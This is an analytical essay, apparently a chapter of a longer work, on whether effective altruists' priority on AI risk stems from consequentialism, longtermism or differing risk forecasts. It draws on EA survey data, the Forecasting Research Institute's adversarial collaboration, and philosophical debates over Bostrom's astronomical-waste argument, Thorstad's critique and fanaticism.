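Effective altruists had warned against this kind of reasoning long before FTX collapsed. Some warnings were based on principle, such as MacAskill's view that it is plausibly wrong to do harm even when it brings about the best outcome, but most were arguments a utilitarian could accept.

In "Ends Don't Justify Means (Among Humans)" (2008), Yudkowsky argues that evolution has made people prone to convince themselves that whatever brings them power is also good for everyone else. He concludes that people who reason their way to lying or stealing for the greater good should suspect that reasoning, however convincing it seems. Two months before FTX collapsed, Open Philanthropy co-founder Holden Karnofsky argued in "EA is about maximization, and maximization is perilous" that people who try to maximize one thing will sacrifice everything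 else for it, and that they are probably wrong about what to maximize. He wanted effective altruists to temper their ideas with moderation and ordinary decency. 80,000 Hours also advises its readers against taking seriously harmful jobs, even when the benefits seem to outweigh the harm.

The movement celebrated Bankman-Fried despite these warnings. MacAskill had encouraged him as a student to earn money in order to give it away, and 80,000 Hours had presented him as a model for others. After FTX collapsed, 80,000 Hours added a notice to its interview with him saying it no longer endorsed him as a positive example. Celebrating him doesn't show that the movement approved of fraud, because its leaders could have praised his donations without knowing where the money came from. Law's results are a more direct challenge, because if effective altruists score well above the general public on instrumental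 harm, many of them may not have accepted the warnings.

The utilitarian warnings also have a philosophical problem. If the only reason not to steal is that stealing usually turns out badly, someone confident that it will turn out well this time has no reason to refrain. Ellison's testimony suggests that Bankman-Fried had seen this. A utilitarian can reply that people should distrust such confidence, and that Bankman-Fried's fraud ruined customers and lost effective altruism money and trust. A deontologist would say that he wronged his customers as soon as he took their money, whether or not he could have paid it back.

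The threat of extinction makes it more tempting to allow an exception, but people who expect AI to kill everyone don't necessarily do so. Yudkowsky, one of the most pessimistic, wrote in Time magazine in 2023 that governments should agree to halt the training of the most powerful AI systems and be willing to bomb a data centre that broke the agreement. He has also said that individuals should not turn to violence. Many people who have never considered themselves utilitarians make the same distinction between a state that enforces an agreement and a person who takes the law into their own hands.

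## Whether moral beliefs predict who prioritizes AI risk

If consequentialism explains why effective altruists put AI first, the consequentialists among them should do so more often than the rest. The 2019 Effective Altruism Survey asked about both moral theories and causes, so its data would allow that comparison. The organisers of the 2014 survey planned a similar test but abandoned it. The main analyses of the 2022 and 2024 surveys relate people's priorities to traits such as age and gender, involvement in the movement and several specific beliefs, but not to their moral theory. In 2019, as in 2014, a mostly consequentialist sample favoured poverty over AI. *EA Survey 2019 Series Cause Prioritization* reports that global poverty received the most top-priority ratings, followed by climate change and then AI.

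The specific beliefs in the later surveys include longtermism, which critics blame for the focus on AI at least as often as they blame consequentialism.

### Four beliefs and the causes that go with them

About 3,000 people rated causes in the 2022 survey, which ran in November and December of that year. They also said how far they agreed with eight statements. People who agreed with one of the following four tended to agree with the others:

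| Statement | Agreed | Disagreed |
|---|---|---|
| I am comfortable supporting work with a low probability of success and a high impact | 66% | 19% |
| Effects on the very long-term future matter most when it comes to doing good | 46% | 37% |
| I am roughly risk-neutral, even if this makes it likelier that I have no impact at all | 37% | 41% |
| Most of the future's expected value lies in the experiences of digital minds or other nonbiological beings | 27% | 43% |

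Rethink Priorities averaged each respondent's four answers and compared that average with how much higher the respondent rated longtermist causes (AI, biosecurity, nuclear security and other existential risks) than near-term ones (global poverty and mental health). The correlation was 0.55, which is high for survey questions about attitudes. The beliefs therefore account for about 30% of the variation in priorities (0.55 squared), and the rest is variation among people who gave similar answers. Using the four answers to guess each respondent's priorities would reduce the typical error by about 16%, compared with guessing the average for everyone.

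Part of that 70% is noise, since the same person might tick "near-top priority" one day and "top priority" the next. The rest must come from things the four statements don't cover. None of the eight statements was about how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe or whether anyone could do much to prevent one, and both questions are directly relevant to whether to fund the work.

The four statements also measure more than ethics. The statement about the long-term future is mainly a moral claim. Those about low probabilities and risk neutrality concern how to act under uncertainty, and a deontologist deciding where to donate could agree with both. The statement about digital minds combines a moral view, that such minds would matter, with a prediction that there will be a great many of them. On its own, the statement about the long-term future correlated at 0.46 with a preference for longtermist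 causes, accounting for about 21% of the variation. The statement about low-probability work predicted that preference about equally well. David Moss, who works on the survey at Rethink Priorities, suspects that supporters of the two kinds of cause differ more in their views about evidence than in how much they value the near or distant future.

The four beliefs were also much more strongly associated with higher ratings for AI than for biosecurity or nuclear security. If longtermism simply made people care more about human survival, it should have raised their ratings of all three. Perhaps preventing pandemics and nuclear war also appeals to people who care mainly about the present, so longtermists don't stand out among supporters. Or longtermists may think a pandemic or nuclear war is much less likely than AI to end humanity's future altogether, in which case their priorities depend on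 a forecast as well as their ethics.

The 2024 survey repeated the questions with about 1,850 respondents. In *Which cause areas do Effective Altruism community members prioritize?*, Ballan reports that around 70% rated AI risk as a top or near-top priority, about the same share as for global health and poverty. The same four beliefs were still associated with higher ratings for AI risk, as was disagreeing that the movement should defer to mainstream experts.

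Between the two surveys, the average rating for AI rose, while average agreement with the longtermist statement fell by about a tenth of a point on a five-point scale. The rise therefore can't be due to respondents becoming more longtermist or to more longtermists taking the survey, because either would have raised average agreement. The rapid progress of AI after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022 is a likelier cause.

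### Rating AI highly without putting the long term first

These figures set a lower limit on how many effective altruists rate AI highly without endorsing strong longtermism. In 2022, 46% agreed that long-term effects matter most, and the slight fall in average agreement suggests that the share was no higher in 2024. Even if everyone in that 46% rated AI as a top or near-top priority, they would account for only 46 of the 70 percentage points. At least 24% of respondents, or about a third of AI's supporters (24 ÷ 70 = 34%), must therefore have rated AI highly without agreeing with the statement.

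The share of respondents who rate AI highly without agreeing that the long-term future matters most is probably above the 24% minimum, because some longtermists surely prefer other causes. If the belief and the priority were unrelated, the share would be 0.70 × 0.54, or about 38%. They are positively related, so the true share is probably between 24% and 38%. This calculation combines two surveys with different respondents, but the 2022 survey alone supports a similar conclusion. In that year, 64% gave a longtermist cause their highest rating, so at least about 18% did so without agreeing that the long-term future matters most.

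The 24% includes people who neither agreed nor disagreed. At least 7% must have disagreed and still rated AI highly, because 37% disagreed in 2022 and only 30% didn't rate AI highly in 2024.

The statement also expresses longtermism in its strong form. Someone who thinks that future generations matter a great deal, but no more than justice or the people alive now, would disagree with it, even though her concern about AI might depend on future people. A consequentialist with a person-affecting view could also reject it, because she has no reason to put the distant future first. The calculation shows that many effective altruists support work on AI without being strong longtermists, but it can't show how many would still support it if they gave future people no weight.

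Some of them may expect AI to kill people alive today. A reader of the 2024 results asked why anyone would class AI as a longtermist cause when many in the movement think the danger could arrive within ten years. Moss replied that people who rated AI highly wanted longtermist causes to receive almost twice the share of the movement's resources that other respondents did, and that agreement with the longtermist statement strongly predicted a high rating for AI.

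The finding about resources is weaker evidence than it looks, because the survey called that category "Longtermist (including global catastrophic risks)". Parents who feared that AI would kill their own children would probably have chosen it too. The finding about the longtermist statement is better evidence, because that statement mentions neither AI nor catastrophes. It shows that longtermists are more likely than others to support work on AI, but a large minority of supporters could still have other reasons.

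### Involvement in the movement

Of the background traits that the 2024 survey compared, Ballan calls involvement in the movement "by far the strongest predictor" of people's priorities, ahead of age, gender, ethnicity, student status and year of joining. The researchers analysed beliefs separately, so this doesn't show that involvement predicts priorities better than longtermist beliefs do. Highly engaged respondents wanted 39% of the movement's resources to go to longtermist causes and 30% to near-term causes that help people, compared with 30% and 46% among less engaged respondents. Moss and Schmiess found the same tendency in an earlier edition of the survey.

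Newcomers may pick up both the ethics and the priority from other members, but self-reported engagement can't account for the whole link. For a third factor to produce a correlation of 0.55 by itself, its correlations with the beliefs and with the priorities must multiply to 0.55, which takes about 0.74 each if they are equal. In 2022, 47% of highly engaged respondents gave their highest rating only to longtermist causes, compared with 26% of the less engaged. This implies a correlation of only about 0.2 between engagement and priorities. Other social influences, such as a person's friends or the forums they read, could be stronger, and self-reported engagement measures them crudely.

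Priorities may also affect engagement. Someone who already fears AI can find many jobs and grants in the movement, and the survey describes its highest level of engagement partly as leading a local group or working for an affiliated organisation. A nurse who gives a fifth of her salary to charities recommended by GiveWell may count as less engaged than a junior employee of an AI safety group. Moss agrees that engagement isn't the same as commitment, but points out that people who have taken the Giving What We Can pledge also lean towards longtermist causes.

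In a follow-up survey of about 600 people in the winter of 2023–24, most said that effective altruism's ideas had done more than its causes to attract them to the movement. About 57% thought they would probably have joined even if the movement had done little about the causes they cared about most at the time, while 32% thought they probably wouldn't have. These answers fit the view that people accept the ideas first and the priorities later. But people often misremember why they joined something, and the question was about the movement's principles in general, which need not include consequentialism.

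Members also overestimate how highly their fellow members rate AI. *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys* reports a spring 2024 survey by AE Studio, a company that works on AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. It surveyed about 250 effective altruists who spent more than five hours a week on a particular cause. They expected others in the movement to call AI risk a "very promising" cause, but most respondents called it only "somewhat promising". They also predicted that more than 40% would agree that longtermist causes should be the movement's primary focus, but about 25% did. If newcomers adopt the views they believe their group holds, this mistake could push them towards AI. The respondents themselves had evidently resisted such pressure, since they hadn't adopted the view they attributed to others.

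The survey probably understates support for AI, because AE Studio excluded people who worked on technical alignment from this sample. Moss objected that in the much larger Effective Altruism Survey, highly engaged members rank AI and biosecurity above both poverty and animal welfare. He also thought respondents might have taken "promising" to mean young and with room to grow, and so called a cause promising without wanting it to come first. In his view, the movement is divided over longtermism rather than lukewarm about it.

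AE Studio separately surveyed about 125 alignment researchers and compared their moral attitudes with those of the effective altruists. Both groups scored low on traditionalism (respect for authority, loyalty and custom) and high on compassion. The effective altruists scored significantly higher on compassion, and the researchers significantly higher on liberty, which covers personal freedom and resistance to government control. If concern about AI grew mainly out of compassion, we would expect the researchers to score at least as high on compassion as the effective altruists. But the questionnaire had no questions about consequentialism or future people, and many things besides moral attitudes affect who becomes a researcher. About nine in ten of the researchers were men, compared with about two in three of the effective altruists.

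### Disagreement about the size of the risk

Two people with the same ethics will reach different conclusions about AI if one expects a catastrophe and the other doesn't. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes an attempt to find out why informed people disagree about the risk. In April and May 2023, the institute brought together 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics. The worried participants were experts recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy and other effective altruists. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters, people with outstanding records at predicting world events, and two were experts on AI risk. For eight weeks, both groups read background material, argued online and on video calls, and revised their forecasts.

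The median forecast of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 fell from 25% at the start to 20% at the end in the worried group, and rose from 0.10% to 0.12% among the sceptics. The institute counted extinction, or a collapse of civilisation lasting at least a million years, as an existential catastrophe. Three of the six worried participants who lowered their forecasts said they had done so because politicians and the public had begun to give the danger more attention after the release of GPT-4.

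In expected-value terms, the benefit of removing a given fraction of a risk is proportional to the size of the risk. Such work is therefore worth about 170 times as much on the worried group's forecast as on the sceptics' (20 ÷ 0.12 ≈ 167), however much one values human survival. Moral views still matter, because counting everyone who might ever live can multiply the stakes by far more than 170. But people who agree about ethics can disagree about whether to prioritize AI risk because their forecasts differ.

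Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding doesn't explain the gap. They also agreed that AI would probably outperform people at almost all economically important thinking by 2100, with median forecasts of 88% and 90%. They disagreed about how soon AI would go far beyond human abilities, how often it would develop dangerous goals, how hard it would be for AI to kill everyone, and how well society would respond. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly. The worried group reasoned from the extinction of large mammals on most continents after humans arrived, and put more trust in theoretical arguments with many steps.

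None of these is a disagreement about what matters morally. Several sceptics considered even their own forecasts worryingly high. One said that a 1% risk was high, and another thought that a 1% chance of losing 60% of humanity called for the same policies as a 25% chance. The groups' forecasts were also closer over a longer period. The sceptics' median forecast was a 30% chance that AI would cause extinction, a collapse in population or very low wellbeing within the next thousand years, and the worried group's was 40%.

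The Forecasting Research Institute didn't test whether the two groups had different ethics. Its study also can't separate the influence of the movement from the influence of the evidence, because it found its worried experts through effective altruists. For both groups, one of the most informative signs would be whether their own peers had changed their minds about the risk. The institute thinks participants would mostly take such a change to mean that surprising new evidence had appeared. But we would also expect participants to find their peers' views informative if people partly learn how worried to be from those around them.

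A high estimate of the risk could even lead someone to longtermism. An engineer who comes to expect a catastrophe in her own lifetime may start reading about it, and because longtermists wrote much of what she reads, she may adopt their reasons too. Researchers could survey the same people over several years about their ethics and their forecasts to see which usually changes first.

People who debate AI in public also disagree more about forecasts than about ethics. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2025) used language models to break down the arguments of guests on Lex Fridman's interview podcast. They compared 7,526 pairs of conflicting arguments about existential risk and looked for the premises behind each conflict. On average, 40% of these disagreements were about causes and effects, 26% about forecasts, 19% about present facts and only 11% about values. For example,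 Yann LeCun, an AI pioneer, thinks developers can manage the danger as they go, while Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist, thinks nobody can control a superintelligent machine forever. Both treat extinction as unacceptable, but they disagree about whether AI will improve slowly enough for safety measures to keep up and whether people could recover from a failure.

Speakers often leave their values unstated, so the models may have missed some moral disagreements even though they were meant to fill in missing premises. The guests were also mostly debating whether AI is dangerous, and people with very different ethics can agree that extinction would be terrible. Values could matter much more to the priority claim, which the guests weren't debating.

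## The argument from the value of the long-term future

The best-known argument for the priority claim does depend on values. It starts from the number of people who could live if humanity survives. In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom (2003) estimated this number for the Virgo Supercluster, a collection of galaxies that includes our own. The supercluster contains about 10<sup>13</sup> stars, and if each could support ten billion people, 10<sup>23</sup> people could live there. On these figures, every second of delay in settling the stars loses more than ten trillion possible lives.

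Bostrom concluded that utilitarians should care much more about safety than about developing technology as fast as possible. Galaxies last for billions of years, so a few decades of delay would waste only a tiny fraction of what they could support, whereas extinction would waste all of it. By his estimate, lowering existential risk by one percentage point would justify a delay of more than ten million years, since ten million years is 1% of a billion.

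Bostrom returned to the argument in "Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority" (2013). Greaves and MacAskill then tried to make it more rigorous and less dependent on utilitarianism in "The Case for Strong Longtermism" (2021).

### The premises

In its simplest form, the argument has six premises:

1. The future could hold a very large number of lives. (Empirical)
2. Those lives would be good on average. (Partly empirical, partly a claim about value)
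3. Creating good lives adds value in proportion to their number. (A claim about value)
4. A life is worth the same whenever someone lives it. (A claim about value)
5. People alive now can lower the risk of extinction. (Empirical)
6. People should do whatever has the highest expected value. (A claim about right action)

If all six are true and the numbers are large enough, people should put reducing extinction risk ahead of almost everything else.

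Estimates of the number of future lives vary widely. If humanity stays on Earth for a million years, as a typical mammal species might, and ten billion people live in each century, there will be 10<sup>14</sup> future lives. Greaves and MacAskill cite estimates of 10<sup>27</sup> if people settle the solar system and 10<sup>36</sup> if they settle the Milky Way. The largest estimates dominate the expected number of lives even when they are improbable. A 0.01% chance of settling the Milky Way adds 10<sup>32</sup> lives to the expected total. Greaves and MacAskill use 10<sup>24</sup> as their main estimate and also test their argument with 10<sup>18</sup> and 10<sup>14</sup>.

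Bostrom considers it a modest assumption that future lives would be worth living. People commonly think that most lives today are, and a civilisation able to settle other galaxies could probably provide at least minimally good conditions. But it might not provide them, just as rich countries could already spare most farm animals their suffering but don't.

### Bostrom's calculation

The philosopher David Thorstad (2023), in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, examines an example from Bostrom's 2013 paper. Humanity never leaves Earth, and a billion people live at any one time for the next billion years. That makes 10<sup>18</sup> years of human life, or 10<sup>16</sup> lives of 100 years each. Now suppose that someone lowers the risk of extinction by one millionth of one percentage point, which is a probability of 10<sup>−8</sup>:

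10<sup>16</sup> × 10<sup>−8</sup> = 10<sup>8</sup>

The expected benefit is 100 million lives. If only the roughly eight billion people now alive count, it is 80 lives (8 × 10<sup>9</sup> × 10<sup>−8</sup>). Saving 80 lives would be a fine achievement if it were cheap, but it is only about a millionth of Bostrom's total, and the rest comes from future people.

Greaves and MacAskill add costs. They take $4,000 as the price of saving a life with malaria nets, so $100 saves 0.025 lives. For AI, they assume at least a 0.1% chance of a catastrophe as bad as extinction in the coming century, and that $1 billion of well-chosen spending would prevent it in 1% of the cases where it would otherwise happen. Each $100 then lowers the risk by one in a trillion. Their estimates of the future lives that $100 would save in expectation are:

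| Use of $100 | 10<sup>24</sup> future lives | 10<sup>18</sup> future lives | 10<sup>14</sup> future lives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding the remaining large asteroids | 300,000 | 0.3 | 0.00003 |
| Preparing for pandemics | 200 million | 200 | 0.02 |
| Making AI safer | 1 trillion | 1 million | 100 |

Of the three, only AI beats malaria nets on all the estimates. A longtermist who accepts these figures can therefore put AI first without assuming that anyone will settle space. If only people now alive count, the same assumptions give 0.008 lives per $100, about a third of what the nets achieve. A 1% risk of catastrophe would be enough to reverse that comparison.

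The assumption about what $1 billion can do has the least evidence. Greaves and MacAskill admit that no hard data exist on the cost-effectiveness of AI safety work, and they list such figures among the weakest points in their case. They also consider a medieval longtermist, who might have tried to improve the far future by spreading Christianity, perhaps by force, because the benefits of science would not have occurred to her. People today may be overlooking something equally important. They reply that this is a reason for uncertainty, which an expected value already reflects, and that safety research is still more likely to make AI safer than more dangerous. That seems reasonable, but it supports only the claim that the effect is positive and does not show how large it is.

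They also limit their conclusion to the present level of spending and aren't sure it would hold if the world already spent 10% of its income on such work. In *Minimal and Expansive Longtermism*, Greaves and Tarsney likewise argue that the standard arguments support only a minimal form of longtermism.

### What non-consequentialists can accept

Only the premise about right action is distinctively consequentialist, and even that premise combines two ideas. The first is that expected value measures how good an option is under uncertainty, and the second is that people must always choose the best option. A deontologist can accept the first and reject the second, because the best option might violate someone's rights or demand too great a sacrifice. She can also agree that a world with more happy people is better without thinking that this settles what anyone must do.

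Greaves and MacAskill offer non-consequentialists a weaker premise, that people ought to choose an option close to the best when a great deal is at stake, no serious rights would be violated, and the personal sacrifice is comparatively minor. Suppose a woman has already decided to give $1,000 to charity. Giving it to an AI safety group instead of buying malaria nets costs her nothing extra, and neither charity has a right to her money. If the AI group would do vastly more good, a deontologist who believes in a duty to help others could agree that she should choose it, but still think it wrong for her to steal another $1,000 for the group.

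*In defense of stakes sensitivity* calls this principle "extremely modest", since moderate deontologists already allow high stakes to override even serious constraints. The principle is less modest when applied to how much to give in total, because the personal sacrifice can become very large. Someone can accept the priority claim while thinking that nobody has a duty to be an altruist.

One objection is that duties to help may be owed to particular people. Almost any policy that changes the far future also changes who will be born, so it is hard to say whom the policy would help. Philosophers call this the non-identity problem, and Mogensen examines the argument in light of it in *Staking Our Future*. Greaves and MacAskill answer that the same reasoning would undermine most of the duty to fight climate change, since most of the expected damage will fall on people whose existence depends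 on what governments do now.

### Lives that never begin

A deontologist can therefore accept the argument, and a consequentialist can reject it, for instance by holding a person-affecting view, on which creating good lives adds no value. The philosopher Derek Parfit compared a war that kills 99% of humanity with one that kills everyone. He thought the second would be many times worse, because it would also prevent all future lives. If only the people who die matter, the second war is about 1% worse.

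Bostrom considered what a person-affecting utilitarian would say about sudden extinction. He supposed that it would take an average of 40 years from each of the six billion people then alive, which puts the loss in the same range as those from poverty, hunger and disease. He wrote that such a utilitarian should regard the risk as very important, but not as overriding everything else. This conclusion changes if people now alive might survive to enjoy enormously long and good lives, but then they have reason to want advanced technology quickly as well as safely.

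Greaves and MacAskill concede that the case for preventing extinction may depend on controversial views about creating people, so they point to AI disasters that leave a large population alive. A dictator might use AI to conquer the world and then hand power to a machine that enforced his ideology for as long as civilisation lasted. Billions of people, or perhaps mostly conscious AIs, would live under it. On most theories, preventing this would be valuable because it would improve future lives rather than create more of them.

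This is a good reason for many people with person-affecting views to support work on AI safety, but it isn't a reason to fear extinction. It also doesn't persuade people with the strictest person-affecting views, on which the two futures can't be compared because different people would live in them. Greaves and MacAskill think this implication makes those views implausible.

Many people also believe in an asymmetry between creating happy and miserable lives. It would be wrong to conceive a child who was certain to live in constant agony, but a couple who could have a happy child do nothing wrong by remaining childless. One explanation is that a miserable life makes the world worse, while a happy one doesn't make it better.

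Applied strictly, this explanation can reverse Bostrom's conclusion. Suppose one in every 10,000 of his 10<sup>16</sup> future people would be miserable, or 10<sup>12</sup> in all. A total utilitarian would think the happy lives far outweighed the miserable ones. Under the strict asymmetry, the happy lives count for nothing, so lowering the risk of extinction by 10<sup>−8</sup> would, in expectation, save 80 people now alive but add 10,000 miserable lives. Many people would see this as a reason to soften the asymmetry rather than to welcome extinction. They could let happy lives offset miserable ones but add no value beyond that. If the happy lives fully offset the miserable ones, the case for preventing extinction would depend only on the 80 people.

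Large numbers don't help against such views, because any number multiplied by zero is zero, but they do help against some milder departures from total utilitarianism. For example, if part of the future's value comes from diversity, and each additional person adds less of it, Bostrom's argument requires only that some other significant part of the value keep growing with the population.

Discounting future lives weakens the argument far more. If a year of life loses 1% of its value for each year of delay, the whole future is worth about as much as 100 undiscounted years. Bostrom's example has a billion lives per century, so all 10<sup>16</sup> future lives would count as one billion, and his reduction in risk would be worth ten lives rather than 100 million. Bostrom thinks his conclusion can hold with some discounting, whereas Greaves and MacAskill say that even a modest positive rate defeats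 theirs. Greaves and MacAskill are right if the rate is constant. But almost all moral philosophers think that the date of a life makes no difference to its value, and in one survey 38% of economists with expertise in the subject agreed.

### How high risk shortens the future

Even if all the premises about value are true, humanity may not last long enough for them to matter. In *High risk, low reward*, Thorstad assumes total utilitarianism and the use of expected value for the sake of argument. He argues against combining two beliefs that many longtermists hold: that existential risk this century is very high, at around 20%, and that reducing it has astronomical value.

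In his simplest model, every century of human life has the same value, *v*, and every century carries the same risk of extinction, *r*. The expected value of the future is then

*v*(1 − *r*) + *v*(1 − *r*)² + *v*(1 − *r*)³ + … = *v*(1 − *r*)/*r*

A 20% risk makes the future worth only four centuries. A risk of 0.1% makes it worth 999.

Now suppose that someone cuts this century's risk by a tenth and leaves later risks unchanged. If the cut saves humanity, the gain is the rest of this century's value plus the expected future, which comes to *v*/*r*. The chance that the cut makes this difference is a tenth of *r*. When we multiply the two, *r* cancels out:

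| Risk per century | Value gained if humanity survives this century | Chance that the cut saves humanity | Expected value of the cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 5*v* | 2% | 0.1*v* |
| 2% | 50*v* | 0.2% | 0.1*v* |
| 0.1% | 1,000*v* | 0.01% | 0.1*v* |

If the risk of extinction is high, work to reduce it is more likely to save humanity, but humanity will probably die out soon afterwards anyway. Even eliminating this century's risk would be worth only one century of human life.

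In Bostrom's example, a century contains a billion lives. If the risk is 20% in every century, lowering this century's risk by 10<sup>−8</sup> saves about 50 lives (10<sup>−8</sup> × 5 × 10<sup>9</sup>), not 100 million. Bostrom multiplies correctly, but he treats the reduction as a 10<sup>−8</sup> chance of securing the entire billion years. Thorstad points out that humanity would need to keep the risk to roughly two in a million per century to have even a 10<sup>−8</sup> chance of lasting that long. Longtermists' estimates for this century are about 100,000 times higher.

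The same problem affects estimates for particular dangers, because people who survive one may die from another. Thorstad reworks a 2017 estimate by Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie, in which one model put the cost of preventing biological catastrophes at $18 to $50 per year of life saved. With a total extinction risk of 20% per century, the cost rises to between $7,100 and $20,000. If the spending lowers the risk only in this century, the cost rises to between $35,000 and $100,000. The best global health charities save a year of life for about $100.

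Thorstad also tests assumptions more favorable to longtermism. If the value of a century grows with the square of the number of centuries that have passed, cutting this century's risk by a tenth is worth 49,950*v* when the risk per century is 0.2%, but only 4.5*v* when it is 20%. Cutting a 20% risk by a tenth in every future century, which nobody knows how to do, is worth about 0.6*v*.

These results damage claims of astronomical value, but they don't make the work unimportant. If a century contains ten billion lives, 0.1*v* is equivalent to a billion lives. Thorstad accepts that some efforts may be cheap enough to be justified by their benefits to people alive today. On his simplest model, then, longtermists who think the risk is high don't have a vastly stronger reason to reduce it than people who care mainly about the present.

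### Whether the danger will pass

Longtermists can avoid this conclusion if the risk is high now but will soon become very low. Thorstad calls this the time of perils hypothesis, after a phrase of the astronomer Carl Sagan. If the dangerous period lasts *N* centuries, most of the value of cutting this century's risk by a fraction *f* is

*f* × *r* × (1 − *r*)<sup>*N*−1</sup> × *V*<sub>safe</sub>

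The first two terms give the chance that the cut saves humanity this century. The third is the chance of surviving the remaining dangerous centuries, and *V*<sub>safe</sub> is the value of the safe future that follows. With a 20% risk during the dangerous period, cutting this century's risk by a tenth is worth:

| Later risk per century | Danger lasts 2 centuries | 5 centuries | 10 centuries | 50 centuries |
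|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6*v* | 0.9*v* | 0.4*v* | 0.1*v* |
| 0.1% | 16*v* | 8.3*v* | 2.8*v* | 0.1*v* |
| 0.01% | 160*v* | 82*v* | 26.9*v* | 0.1*v* |

The hypothesis must therefore include both a short period of danger and a very large fall in risk. Thorstad compares someone who has a 20% chance of dying on each day of a weekend with someone who faces that chance every day for a year. The first person should do a great deal to survive the weekend, but the second will almost certainly die whatever they do and might as well enjoy the time left.

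He doubts the usual reasons for expecting such a fall in risk. Sagan and Ord hope that humanity will become wiser, but neither explains how wisdom would reduce the risk so much. The researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner argues that richer societies will spend more on safety, but in his model the danger comes from consumption, whereas longtermists mostly fear new technology. Settling other planets would protect people from asteroids and volcanoes, but Ord puts the total natural risk over the next century at one in 10,000, so removing it would hardly change his overall estimate of one in six. A superintelligent machine that could conquer Earth could probably also reach Mars.

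Thorstad sets aside the possibility that AI itself will end the dangerous period, because he thinks it needs a longer discussion than he has room for. Yet this possibility matters most for people who fear AI. *Extinction risk and longtermism*, a reply to his work, argues that superintelligence may be a danger humanity faces only once. If people survive its arrival, that risk may largely disappear, and a benevolent system might also protect them from other threats. The paper puts the chance that something will secure humanity's long-term survival at 5% or 10%. Bentham's Bulldog (2025), in *Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks*, similarly thinks people should take seriously the possibility that the risk will fall to nearly zero.

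Even a 5% chance that risk falls to a very low level after this century would restore most of the longtermist argument. Suppose this century's risk is 20% and every later century's is one in a million. Cutting this century's risk by a tenth is then worth about 20,000*v*. Someone who gives this low-risk future a 5% chance, and otherwise accepts Thorstad's simplest model, should value the cut at about 1,000*v*. The low-risk future would contribute more than the rest of the calculation as long as its probability was above roughly one in 200,000.

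Uncertainty about the risk also lengthens the expected future in less dramatic ways. A constant extinction risk of 0.1% a year, the figure in the British government's Stern Review of climate economics, implies an average of 1,000 more years. The economist Yew-Kwang Ng thinks this figure is at least ten times too high, which implies at least 10,000 years. Someone who considers annual risks of 0.1% and 0.01% equally likely should expect an average of 5,500 more years. Averaging the two risks first would wrongly give about 1,800.

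The probability of the hopeful future is much harder to estimate. A risk of one in a million per century implies an expected survival of 100 million years, and no human institution has lasted for more than a tiny fraction of that. When a reader asked why the reply put the chance at 5% rather than 0.5% or 50%, its author said the figure was "just my subjective judgement". If the chance of the hopeful future were one in a million, it would add only 0.02*v*, a fifth of what Thorstad's simplest model already gives. Two total utilitarians who agree about the danger this century could therefore disagree enormously about the value of reducing it if only one of them thinks lasting safety is a realistic possibility.

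## Small probabilities and large stakes

When a payoff is large enough, an expected-value calculation can favor a bet that will almost certainly fail. Critics such as Gebru see effective altruists' work on AI extinction risk as a bet of this kind. Philosophers call a willingness to take all such bets fanaticism. In *In Defense of Fanaticism*, Hayden Wilkinson (2022) defines fanaticism as the view that for any probability *ε* above zero and any finite value *v*, there is some finite value *V* so large that a chance *ε* of *V*, and otherwise nothing, is better than *v* for certain.

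Pascal's mugging, a story Bostrom published in a 2009 article, shows how a swindler could exploit a fanatic. A mugger who has forgotten his weapon asks Pascal for his wallet and promises to use magic to repay him many times over. Pascal thinks there is a one in a quadrillion chance that the man is honest. The mugger therefore promises him more than a quadrillion times the wallet's value, and if Pascal cares only about expected value, he hands over the wallet.

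Wilkinson gives the example of a donor who can either give $2,000 for malaria nets and save one life for certain, or fund research on computers made of positronium, a form of matter that may be common in the distant future. Such computers might one day run infinitely many blissful minds. Even if the research has a one in 10<sup>100</sup> chance of success, it has the higher expected value.

Total utilitarians who maximize expected value are fanatics, in the sense that a good enough outcome can always make up for a tiny probability of achieving it. Wilkinson points out that many of their opponents have the same problem, including people who care about average wellbeing, give priority to the worst off, or hold some person-affecting views. The problem arises because all of these views allow outcomes to be better without limit.

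### The devil's tickets

Fanaticism is hard to avoid without accepting something else that seems wrong. Beckstead and Thomas (2023), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, imagine a dying woman to whom God has given a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives ten years but works only 99.9% of the time. She accepts, and he keeps offering trades that multiply the years by ten and the probability by 0.999. Each trade seems worth making, because it offers much more life for a slightly lower chance of getting it. She dies that night after 50,000 trades, holding a ticket for 10<sup>50,000</sup> years that had less than a one in 10<sup>21</sup> chance of working.

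Any theory for comparing gambles implies one of three things about this story. If all the trades were good ones, the theory is reckless, Beckstead and Thomas's term for something close to fanaticism. Bankman-Fried's willingness to keep playing double or nothing with the Earth is a real example. If she should have stopped at some point, the theory is timid, because at that point no prize, however large, could make up for a tiny extra risk. If every trade was an improvement and yet the last ticket is worse than the first, the theory gives up transitivity, the principle that if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C.

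One way to be timid is to put an upper limit on how good the world can be. But then the value of helping people on Earth depends on what happens far away. If distant galaxies already hold enough happy people, the world is close to the limit, and rescuing hundreds of millions of people from extreme poverty would add almost no value.

Another way is to ignore any outcome whose probability falls below some threshold. But people can divide outcomes as finely as they like. A 50% chance of ten happy years can be divided into chances of many slightly different ten-year lives, each very improbable, and someone who ignored them all would see no value in the offer. Beckstead and Thomas suggest a better version, which sets aside only the very best and very worst results of a gamble, up to some small total probability, and uses them only to break ties. They think that even this version leads to an extreme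 form of timidity.

Recklessness has its own problems. A reckless person must prefer any chance of an infinite good, however small, to any finite good for certain. Giving any credence at all to a reckless theory also makes a person reckless if she handles moral uncertainty by maximizing expected value across theories, as MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord recommend when the theories share a scale.

### Wilkinson's defense

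Wilkinson thinks fanaticism is the least bad of these options. He grants that it seems absurd but distrusts people's intuitions about small probabilities, because in experiments many people treat even a 1% chance as zero. In one study, some subjects would pay nothing to insure against a 1% chance of a catastrophic loss.

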